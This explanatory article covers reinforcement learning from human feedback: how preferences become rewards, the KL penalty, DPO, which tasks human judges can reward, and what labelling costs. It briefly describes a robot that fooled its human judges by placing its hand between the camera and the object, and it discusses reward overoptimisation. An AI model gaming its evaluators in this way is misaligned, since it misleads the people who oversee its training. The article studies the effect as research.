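# Scope and scalability limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback

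## What is RLHF, and how does it differ from imitation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be better. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most tasks people want a computer to do have no such score, so developers ask people which of two attempts is better and use the answers to build one.

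The modern version of RLHF goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips a second or two long. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) then applied the method to a general-purpose language model, using a recipe that became standard. Labellers preferred even a small version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the full-sized GPT-3.

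### One prompt through the pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues include "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" among their sample requests. A language model that has only been pretrained has learned just to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. It may answer the request, or it may continue with more requests, as though the sentence came from a list of essay topics.

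Training therefore starts with demonstrations, examples of good behaviour that people make for the model to copy. A contractor writes out five sensible ideas, and the developers adjust the model to give each successive token of that answer a higher probability. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. From here on, the model being trained is called the "policy", because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing outputs.

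Next the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. Suppose answer A suggests concrete steps, such as asking for a different project or shadowing someone in another department, while answer B says "stay positive" in five different ways. (Both answers, and their scores below, are invented for illustration.) A labeller reads both and picks A, and that choice is one comparison label. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

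People cannot judge every attempt during training. Christiano and colleagues called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, on the comparison labels and use it to score new outputs in place of people. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next token.

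The reinforcement learning then begins. The policy receives prompts with no human answers or labels attached and produces one complete attempt, called a rollout, for each. The reward model scores the rollouts, so no labeller has to read them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring text more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each change small. The developers can collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the process, although in the InstructGPT work most comparisons came from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

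### From choices to scores

Somehow "A is better than B" has to become a pair of numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. It assumes that every answer y has a hidden score r(y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 1.4 and answer B scores 0.4, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeller will pick A is σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73, or 73%. The predicted chance is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

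To fit the reward model, developers minimise the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labels. If response A scores 1 higher than response B, the loss is 0.31 for a label that favours A and 1.31 for a label that favours B. If labellers chose A over B about 73 times in 100, training would settle on a gap of about 1 between the two scores, because that minimises the average loss for the pair.

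*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Lambert, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. A reward of 1.4 therefore means "better than 0.4, according to these labellers" rather than "good". The formula's predictions also approach certainty as the gap between scores grows, but real labellers' choices never become that predictable, since people misread and misclick at a fairly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

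### What the policy maximises

The policy could simply chase the highest score. In practice developers give it this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt, y is a rollout, π is the policy and π_start is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs. This average is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the policy favours text that the starting model would rarely write. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

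As a hypothetical example of this trade-off, suppose answer A has a raw score of 1.4 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write it. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 ≈ 0.3, so the net score is 1.1. At β = 0.5, the penalty is about 1.5, so the net score is about −0.1.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was fitted to, since the reward model is accurate only on such text, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring reply. Without such a constraint, optimising the score too hard leads to overoptimisation, where the score rises while true quality falls. Most RLHF implementations still used the penalty in 2026, according to Lambert, though many developers of reasoning models, who train on automatically checked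 answers, switch it off.

The objective has an exact solution, and it is worth having because it shows what RLHF is aiming at:

π*(y|x) = π_start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the starting model with every answer reweighted by its score. If the starting model writes two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the better answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the worse at β = 1, 7.4 times at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. An answer with a probability of exactly zero under the starting model stays at zero whatever its score.

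### Copying a text and scoring one

It helps to put the two kinds of training next to each other. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the imitation loss

−log π(y*|x), where y* is a text that a person wrote.

Reinforcement learning, in the basic form that Lambert gives, changes the model's parameters in proportion to

w · ∇ log π(y|x), where y is a text that the policy wrote.

∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of change that makes the text y more likely. Both procedures use it, since lowering the imitation loss means moving in that direction for y*. They differ in who writes the text and in the weight w. In imitation, a demonstrator writes the text and the weight is always 1, so training can only make the demonstrated text more likely. In RLHF, the model writes the text and w measures how good it is, commonly relative to the average of other attempts.

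Suppose the policy writes four answers to the career prompt and the reward model scores them 1.4, 0.4, 0.0 and −0.2. Subtracting the average score, 0.4, gives weights of +1.0, 0, −0.4 and −0.6. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and it leaves the second alone. (The KL penalty would shift these weights a little.) The update does not use the answer that the contractor wrote for supervised fine-tuning, and it would work the same way on a prompt that no human had answered. In this sense, RLHF is a non-imitative training signal, because it scores the model's own answers instead of giving the model an example to copy.

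Imitation aims to match the demonstrators. Lambert shows that minimising the imitation loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the training texts to the policy, which reaches zero only when the policy reproduces that distribution. A perfect imitator therefore writes both brilliant and poor answers as often as its demonstrators do. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, add that a learner with only a fixed set of demonstrations cannot explore behaviour missing from that set, which makes it hard to improve on the demonstrations.

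RLHF has a different target, the reweighted distribution given above, which depends on demonstrators only through the starting model. It can therefore aim for better behavior than the demonstrators showed. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where "we can only *recognize* the desired behavior", such as controlling a robot with many joints and an inhuman body, which a person can hardly steer by hand but can easily watch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, likewise notes that imitation can teach anything people can demonstrate but not what they can only judge. Even where people can do the task, picking the best of several attempts and making similar ones more likely can lift the policy above the average demonstration.

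RLHF can still fall short of its aim. Reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of outputs the policy produces, so the policy must sometimes write a good answer before the reward can reinforce it. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that needed a round of imitation first because its outputs were too malformed to grade. Quality is also still limited, now by how well the judges can tell answers apart.

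A navigation experiment provides direct evidence that the choice of update matters. Lambert describes this 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues, in which models were trained on absolute directions and then tested on relative ones. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%. However, steps in such a task are either right or wrong, so the result supports reinforcement learning over imitation but provides little evidence about human judgement as the source of the reward.

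*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan et al., 2025) argues that RLHF implicitly performs imitation learning on the distribution of the preference data. This is mathematically consistent with the account above, since both procedures pull the policy towards a target distribution. But in RLHF people shape that target by choosing among the model's own outputs, rather than by writing examples themselves as in supervised fine-tuning. The difference matters here because a model that "imitates" the RLHF target can end up doing things none of its labellers could do.

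### Dropping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes a piece of the pipeline. They started from the exact solution and turned it around, so that the reward appears as a function of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the Z(x) terms, because both answers share the same prompt. The resulting formula predicts people's choices from the policy's own probabilities. Developers can then train the policy directly on the comparison labels, raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones. The changes are largest for the pairs that the policy currently ranks most wrongly. This method needs neither a separate reward model nor any rollouts during training.

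DPO changes how a model learns from comparisons, but it still needs the labels and does not increase their supply. A drawback of the basic version is that the policy learns from pairs collected earlier, and nothing scores its current outputs.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarisation and short dialogue. In DPO, the policy itself serves as an implicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) starts from the observation that such models often do worse than explicit reward models. The paper proves that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them, so the need to learn both does not explain the gap. In an accompanying experiment, implicit reward models learned to check a certain kind of route through a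 network without being able to produce one.

### What "general" could mean

The two main alternatives to comparison labels as a source of reward are verifiable rewards and AI feedback. A verifiable reward is computed by an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a match with a known answer. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) defines training on verifiable rewards as maximising the expected correctness of the outputs. AI feedback uses a model's judgements where RLHF would use a person's.

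How far RLHF could serve as a general training signal depends on what "general" means. It could mean that the signal works across tasks, and can reward outputs as different as a eulogy, a tax plan and a proof. It could mean that the signal works across levels of ability, and still ranks better outputs above worse ones when the policy is more capable than its human judges. Or it could mean that the signal works across amounts of training, and the score still tracks quality however much the policy optimises against it.

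A training signal can be scalable without having broad scope, and vice versa. The result of a game of Go is a sound reward for both a beginner and a program that beats every human, and it stays reliable however long a program trains on it, but it applies to only one task. Demonstrations cover every task that people can perform, but they provide no target above the skill of the people demonstrating.

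## Which tasks can human judgement reward?

Human preferences are useful for training only under certain conditions. Anyone can say which of two eulogies, tax plans or proofs they prefer, so RLHF looks far more widely applicable than training on a game score. But judges must be able to recognise the better output, and do so quickly enough for their time to be affordable. Whatever makes the output better must be visible when they judge it, and they must broadly agree on what they are looking for. The policy must also already produce better outputs sometimes.

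### The five conditions

Whether a person can recognise the better of two answers depends on the person as much as on the task. Any fluent reader of English can tell which of two rewrites of a clumsy English paragraph is clearer, but would need to know Finnish to tell which of two Finnish translations is more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their labellers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to make, though some labellers used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Skipping keeps bad labels out of the data but leaves the skipped task without any reward of its own.

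A task can take too long to judge even when the judge is competent. A labeller can read a Reddit post and two short summaries of it in a couple of minutes. To compare two summaries of a novel properly, the labeller must have read the novel, and by a rough calculation, a 100,000-word novel takes almost seven hours at 250 words a minute. Ouyang and colleagues name book summarisation as a task that people find difficult to evaluate directly. One reader can compare many summaries of the same book, which spreads the reading time over more comparisons, but then the policy learns from only a few books.

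A judge can assess a short story by reading it, because nearly everything that makes it good is on the page. Harm is harder to judge from the text because it depends on what somebody later does with it. Early in the InstructGPT project, labellers marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The team dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs, and replaced it with narrower ones that labellers could answer from the text alone, such as whether an output denigrates a protected class.

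The same problem can occur in physical tasks, but sometimes the judge only needs a better view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

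The policy also has to produce some good behaviour for people to reward. A language model trained on demonstrations already writes some good lists of career ideas, so a labeller can pick those. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player who presses buttons at random almost never makes progress, so a judge has hardly any better behaviour to choose.

Agreement on the aim matters because the reward model combines everybody's choices into one score. People who compare summaries of a Reddit post may differ over details but can still agree that a reader who sees only the summary should learn what the post said. On other tasks, people want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a chatbot to keep users on its platform for as long as possible, which the users may not want. They conclude that no single system can fit everyone's preferences. More labels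 would give a more precise estimate of the average preference, but they would not settle whose preference should count.

Researchers can also disagree with the labellers they hire. In an earlier summarisation project, the labellers rated the model's summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. The labellers had applied a different notion of quality from the one the researchers wanted.

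### The founding experiments

In the 2017 backflip experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Members of the team compared pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to a backflip. They made about 900 choices in less than an hour, while Hopper practised for about 70 simulated hours. By the end, Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The team used the same method to teach a second robot to move forward on one leg, and to teach an agent playing the racing game Enduro to keep level with the other cars instead of overtaking them.

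"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" called it unclear how anyone could engineer a reward by hand for behaviours such as a backflip, but OpenAI's announcement includes a backflip reward function that the team wrote in two hours. This short formula rewards backward rotation, and gives more reward when the robot is higher off the ground. It worked, although the team found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained on human choices. The experiment therefore shows that human judgement was a quicker and apparently better way to specify a backflip, not that it was the only way. The judges were the researchers themselves, and the evidence of success is a set of videos, since there is no standard score for a backflip.

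Christiano and colleagues ran a firmer test on tasks with a known score. They hid the score from the learner, trained it on contractors' choices between clips, and then used the score to measure what it had learned. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the learner performed nearly as well after several hundred choices per task as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true score. A member of the team stood in for the contractors on two of the tasks. The researchers also trained the learner on choices made by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. On a task with a four-legged robot, the learner did better with people's choices than with the program's, apparently because the people were instructed to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

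The results on seven Atari games were mixed. With the simulated judge, the learner matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Beam Rider and Pong, but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout, even though every label was correct. Human judges did about as well as the simulated judge on most games, or slightly worse. On Qbert they did much worse, and the learner never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that clips of one or two seconds are confusing in that game. If so, the judges failed to recognize which play was better.

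In Enduro, by contrast, the learner trained on human labels beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score, though a different algorithm trained on that score did about as well. A player who acts at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each of these results with human judges comes from one training run, so small differences mean little.

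In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied RLHF to summarization, a task with no true score. They took Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, and trained one set of models to imitate those summaries. They then collected comparison labels and trained further models with RLHF. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the writers' own in 61% of comparisons, but preferred those of an imitation-only model ten times as large in only 43%.

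A larger RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. This was partly because RLHF had taught the models to write longer summaries within the limit, and longer summaries cover more. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred this model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time. They also gave full marks to 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the originals.

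This is direct evidence that RLHF can produce a model that outperforms its demonstrations. But these demonstrations were casual summaries by Reddit users, which are not a high standard. Stiennon and colleagues also say that they were unable to put the same effort into collecting high-quality demonstrations and compare the two. A model trained to imitate excellent summaries might have closed some of the gap.

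The InstructGPT work tested RLHF beyond summarisation, on the requests OpenAI's customers submitted. Its 1.3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, but GPT-3 had received neither demonstrations nor RLHF, so the result combines the effects of both. The comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time, better measures what the judgements added. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to those who had.

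In about 57% of requests, customers wanted open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were for classification or question answering, where an automatic metric is easier to find. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to public datasets favouring tasks that a program can easily score. The collections also differ from customers' requests in other ways, so the result cannot isolate the value of human judgement.

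InstructGPT also improved on tasks that its labellers had seldom judged. More than 96% of the training data was English, yet the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. This suggests that RLHF can improve performance on tasks that people have not judged. However, the evidence is a handful of examples with hand-picked prompts, and the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

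Robotics researchers still look for ways to make do with few human choices. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start from a rough reward that exists before training, such as an engineer's best guess, and use comparison labels only to learn a correction:

total reward = prior reward + learned correction.

Cao and colleagues had five volunteers make 400 choices between pairs of animations while a simulated robot arm learned to open a window. The prior reward measured only how close the robot's hand was to the object. With this hint, the robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with the baseline, an earlier preference-based method called PEBBLE. The volunteers had some help in judging, because the screen showed a total reward for each clip as a "soft reference". The project also ran policies on a physical robot arm, but a program supplied all the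 preferences for that test.

### When the policy never succeeds

Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the developers sample 16 attempts. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁶ ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16%.

In the other 99.84% of cases, the judge sees 16 failures. If they are all equally bad, every score equals the average, every weight w in the update is zero, and the policy does not change. The developers would need about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of seeing a success.

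The difficulty is finding the rare success, since the objective can favour it strongly. If the successful answer scores 1 point more than every failure and β = 0.1, the exact solution from the previous section multiplies its odds by about 22,000, so the ideal policy would give it about 69% of the time. Training cannot move towards the ideal policy while the current policy's samples contain no success to reinforce.

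A large training run helps somewhat. With 10,000 prompts, all at the same odds, 16 attempts each would produce about 16 successes in total. The policy could learn slowly from those if the reward model scored them correctly. But labellers read only a small share of the outputs, so they would probably never have seen a success, and the reward model would have to identify one without having been trained on an example. If the odds were one in a billion, the same run would almost certainly produce no successes.

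In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games, including Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are notoriously hard to explore. In most runs, a program chose between clips using the true game score, which rules out human error. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye even with the full schedule of labels, and extra labels did not help on Hero. When an agent explores badly, its clips all look alike, so choosing between them gives it very little information.

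Demonstrations helped a great deal. The agent imitated recorded human play before preference training began and continued to learn from the recordings during it. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement. On Private Eye, however, preference training made the agent worse than imitation alone unless the recordings also served as examples of preferred behaviour.

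Unlike a pass-or-fail check, human judges can rank failures, which helped in Enduro. But to reward partial progress, they have to know what counts as progress. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human judges favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the resulting reward model trapped the agent in "repetitive and fruitless behaviors". Perhaps ranking worked better in Enduro because getting closer to the car in front leads to overtaking it, while a promising direction in a maze may lead nowhere.

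The 2025 robotics work fits the same pattern. On a physical arm that had to pick up a block and carry it to a target, policies trained with PEBBLE succeeded in 0% of trials, even after 800,000 steps of simulated training. Policies that also had the prior reward for moving the hand towards the block succeeded in 95%. When the robot never touches the block, the judge has little to compare. But the prior reward defines part of the task as well as guiding exploration, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from exploration.

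For a language model, pretraining and demonstrations serve the same purpose as the recorded games by making good outputs common enough for the judge to find some.

### Is judging easier than producing?

RLHF is most attractive for tasks where people can judge work that is better than they could produce themselves. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), who co-led the InstructGPT team, argues that evaluating an AI system's work should be easier than generating it, and that an AI assistant can make evaluation easier still. People can supervise the assistant too, because its help should also be easier to evaluate than to produce.

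The task Leike cares about most is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A model trained to copy human researchers' demonstrations of this work would reach roughly their level. Leike claims that the researchers could train a more capable model by judging its research instead.

On many tasks, judging an answer is probably easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku means searching through possibilities, but checking a completed grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. A backflip and most jokes are also easier to judge than to produce. Comparing two answers can be easier still, because a judge can often see that one is better without knowing whether either is right.

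Subtle software bugs are harder to judge. While Leike was at OpenAI, his team asked people to tell correct programs from flawed ones. The researchers knew the answers from test cases, but the judges could neither run the code nor write tests. Some had help from a "critic", a model trained to point out flaws. Judges with the critic were more accurate on average, but the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Leike remarked that people are "not that great" at this kind of evaluation.

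The experiment was designed to measure the critic, so it does not directly compare judging with programming. The judges were also at a disadvantage to working programmers, who would run the code. But the experiment shows how much the advantage of judging can depend on tools. A bug that crashes a program in its first second may be very hard to spot by reading the code, because the reader has to work out what every line does to find the one that is wrong.

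Long proofs are easier to check than to find, but checking them may still take far too long for RLHF. Finding the proof of a new theorem might take a mathematician a year, while checking it takes days. If an expert needed 20 hours to check one proof (an invented figure), comparing two proofs would take 40 hours, and 1,000 comparison labels would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. RLHF needs judgements that are fast and accurate in absolute terms, so it isn't enough for judging a proof to be easier than producing it. Mathematicians can avoid checking by hand if they write proofs in a formal language that a program checks, but the reward is then a verifiable one rather than a human judgement.

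Even the relative claim is doubtful for plans whose effects take years. To decide which of two flood-defence plans will serve a city better over thirty years, a judge has to predict rainfall, building costs and where people will live, just as the planner did. The judge can still reject a plan with an obvious flaw, such as leaving out the river, but between two competent plans the preference may mostly reflect which is better written. The results would settle the matter, but they would arrive decades too late to train the model. Leike accepts that many questions lack a good test based on outcomes. One of his examples is whether an AI agent harmed somebody during a long series of actions, since no developer wants to let the harm happen in order to find out.

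Training can also change how easy a task is to judge. In another experiment that Leike describes, people had 45 seconds to decide whether a model's solution to a grade-school maths problem was correct. People's accuracy fell as the model was trained for correctness alone, even though the problems stayed the same and only the way the model wrote its solutions changed. People who can judge a model's outputs today may therefore not be able to judge them after more training.

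Leike's premise is strongest for tasks where a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. It is weakest where recognising a good answer takes the same knowledge as finding one, and long-term planning is probably the clearest example.

### Eight tasks compared

The table applies the five conditions to eight tasks. Its entries are estimates. Those for the backflip, the Reddit summaries and Montezuma's Revenge are based largely on the experiments above, and most of the others are based on reasoning.

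| Task | Can a judge recognise the better output? | In affordable time? | Is what matters visible? | Does the policy sometimes succeed? | Do judges agree on the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated backflip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of a Reddit post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Yes, if the clips differ | Yes | Partly, because short clips hide long-term progress | Not without demonstrations | Mostly |
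| Summary of a novel | Yes, after reading the novel | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Program with a possible subtle bug, judged by reading | Unreliably | Sometimes | Often only when the program runs | Yes | Yes |
| Long proof of a new theorem | Experts only | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Thirty-year flood-defence plan | Only if one plan has obvious flaws | Not to any useful standard | No | Hard to know | Partly |
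| Answer to a contested moral question | Only by the judge's own values | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |

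## How much human judgement does RLHF need, and what does it cost?

The labour cost of RLHF is the product of three numbers:

cost = number of labels × hours per label × pay per hour

Published projects have used from several hundred to more than a million labels. A judgement can take from about three seconds, for a video game clip, to almost two hours, for a piece of professional work. Judges may earn anything from the minimum wage to several hundred dollars an hour. Hourly pay tends to be higher for work that takes longer to judge, because that work often needs a specialist.

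### The number of labels

Christiano and colleagues trained each simulated robot on 700 human choices and each Atari agent on 5,500. Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models, using labellers' picks of the best of four texts. Larger projects on chat assistants followed. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used people's choices between replies in a conversation, and Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) did the same with several times as many labels.

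| Project | What the judge compared | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | 5,500 per game |
| Ziegler and colleagues, writing style | Four continuations of 24 tokens | 5,000 per style |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Four summaries | 60,000 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries of a Reddit post | 64,832 |
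| Ouyang and colleagues | Four to nine answers, ranked | About 33,000 prompts (by arithmetic, 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs) |
| Bai and colleagues | Two replies in a conversation | About 160,000 |
| Touvron and colleagues | Two replies in a conversation | About 1.4 million |

These counts are only roughly comparable. Choosing between two texts gives one pairwise comparison, picking the best of four gives three, and ranking nine gives 36. Ziegler and colleagues' totals also include labels they collected to check progress, and repeat answers to the 5% of questions that they sent to five labellers each.

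The table also shows how many labels developers used, which may be more than they needed. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its writing to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. A version trained on 20,000 choices did about as well. The researchers suggest that style needs few labels because a pretrained language model already distinguishes happy text from sad text. A chat assistant has to learn what people want from recipes, cover letters, medical questions and much else, which probably explains a good part of the rise from thousands of labels to more than a million.

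Few developers published comparable totals for leading models after 2022, and Meta was already an exception when it did so in 2023. OpenAI withheld details of how it had built its datasets from its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 gave the mix of its preference data in percentages but no total. Some developers still publish data for others to use. NVIDIA, for example, released HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, with more than 40,000 preferences from human annotators. Readers can infer little from that number about how many labels are used to train a leading commercial model. Much of the public evidence for 2025 and 2026 instead concerns what developers spend on human experts.

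### What the reward model saves

Suppose a training run produces 10 million rollouts, and a person paid $100 an hour needs five minutes to judge each one (all three figures are invented). Judging them all would take about 833,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person, and would cost about $83 million.

If people label 50,000 comparisons at five minutes each, the work takes about 4,200 hours, or roughly two years for one person, and the cost falls to about $420,000. The reward model trained on those labels then scores all 10 million rollouts, or 200 per label.

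Published runs show savings of roughly the same size. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million attempts per policy, or 33 per label for summarisation and 400 per label for style. Stiennon and colleagues ran 1 million attempts per policy with about 65,000 labels, or 15 per label. That ratio understates the saving because the team trained many policies during the project and reused its labels, training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far. Christiano and colleagues estimate that a reward model cut the experience people had to judge by a factor of roughly 1,000.

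Ziegler and colleagues also tested how much worse a policy performs when it learns from a reward model instead of a score for every attempt. They replaced the human judge with a program that rated how positive a text was, and trained one policy directly on its ratings. Other policies learned from reward models trained on a limited number of the program's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, a policy scored nearly as well as the one trained directly on the ratings. The program always chose the text it rated higher, so people, who make mistakes and disagree, might have to supply more labels for the same result.

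The saving made human judgement cheap for short, simple tasks. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per choice. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 choices cost about $36, or 0.7 cents each, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much.

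By 2020 the labels cost far more. The summarisation dataset took "thousands of labeler hours", according to Stiennon and colleagues. Even 2,000 hours would mean almost two minutes per comparison. The reinforcement learning for their larger model took about 320 GPU-days, which is 7,680 hours on a single graphics processor. An hour of a person's time usually costs more than an hour on one processor, so the labels may well have cost more than that step of the training. (The comparison leaves out pretraining, which takes far more computing.)

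A count of labels also leaves out much of the work. Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries and discussed their disagreements, then wrote instructions and gave recruits paid training. They kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities. About 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could measure agreement. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call.

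This effort seems to have worked. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a sample of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. But a developer who wants to double the number of labels has to train and supervise the new labellers as well as pay them.

### When one judgement takes hours

A reward model reduces the number of judgements people must make, but not the time each one takes. The table below extends the invented example to a task that takes an expert two hours to judge, again at $100 an hour.

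| | Five minutes per judgement | Two hours per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 labels | 4,200 hours, $420,000 | 100,000 hours, $10 million |
| All 10 million rollouts | 833,000 hours, $83 million | 20 million hours, $2 billion |

The reward model saves 99.5% of the human work in both columns, but the remaining 0.5% grows 24-fold, from about two years of one person's time to about 50.

Two hours is a realistic figure for professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and engineering. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The outputs include slide decks, spreadsheets, design files and videos as well as text. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation received the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces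 of work.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes and cost an estimated $86. Later comparisons on the same task were presumably faster because the expert already knew the brief. Doing the tasks themselves took experts an average of 404 minutes and cost an estimated $361. Judging was therefore much quicker than producing, as Leike expects, and one demonstration cost about as much as four judgements. Still, a judgement cost about 12,000 times as much here as in the Atari experiments.

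Even $86 is probably too low. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated it from the median wage in each occupation, and they note that people this experienced would earn more. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, gives its average pay as $105 an hour. At that rate, 109 minutes would cost about $190 and 50,000 judgements about $9.5 million, close to the $10 million in the invented example.

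GDPval's graders did the same kind of work as RLHF labellers, although their choices are not strictly RLHF labels because GDPval measures models and does not train them. GDPval collected nine comparisons per task for each model, so testing a single model took 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. Other experts had already reviewed every task in the full set an average of five times before any model attempted it. The paper lists the cost of expert graders among the test's limitations.

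People now judge much longer outputs than the video clips of 2017 or the summaries of fewer than 48 tokens in 2020. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks. Models in the 2025 test did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and did steadily worse as the tasks got longer. The tasks on which those models most needed better training were therefore probably also the slowest to judge.

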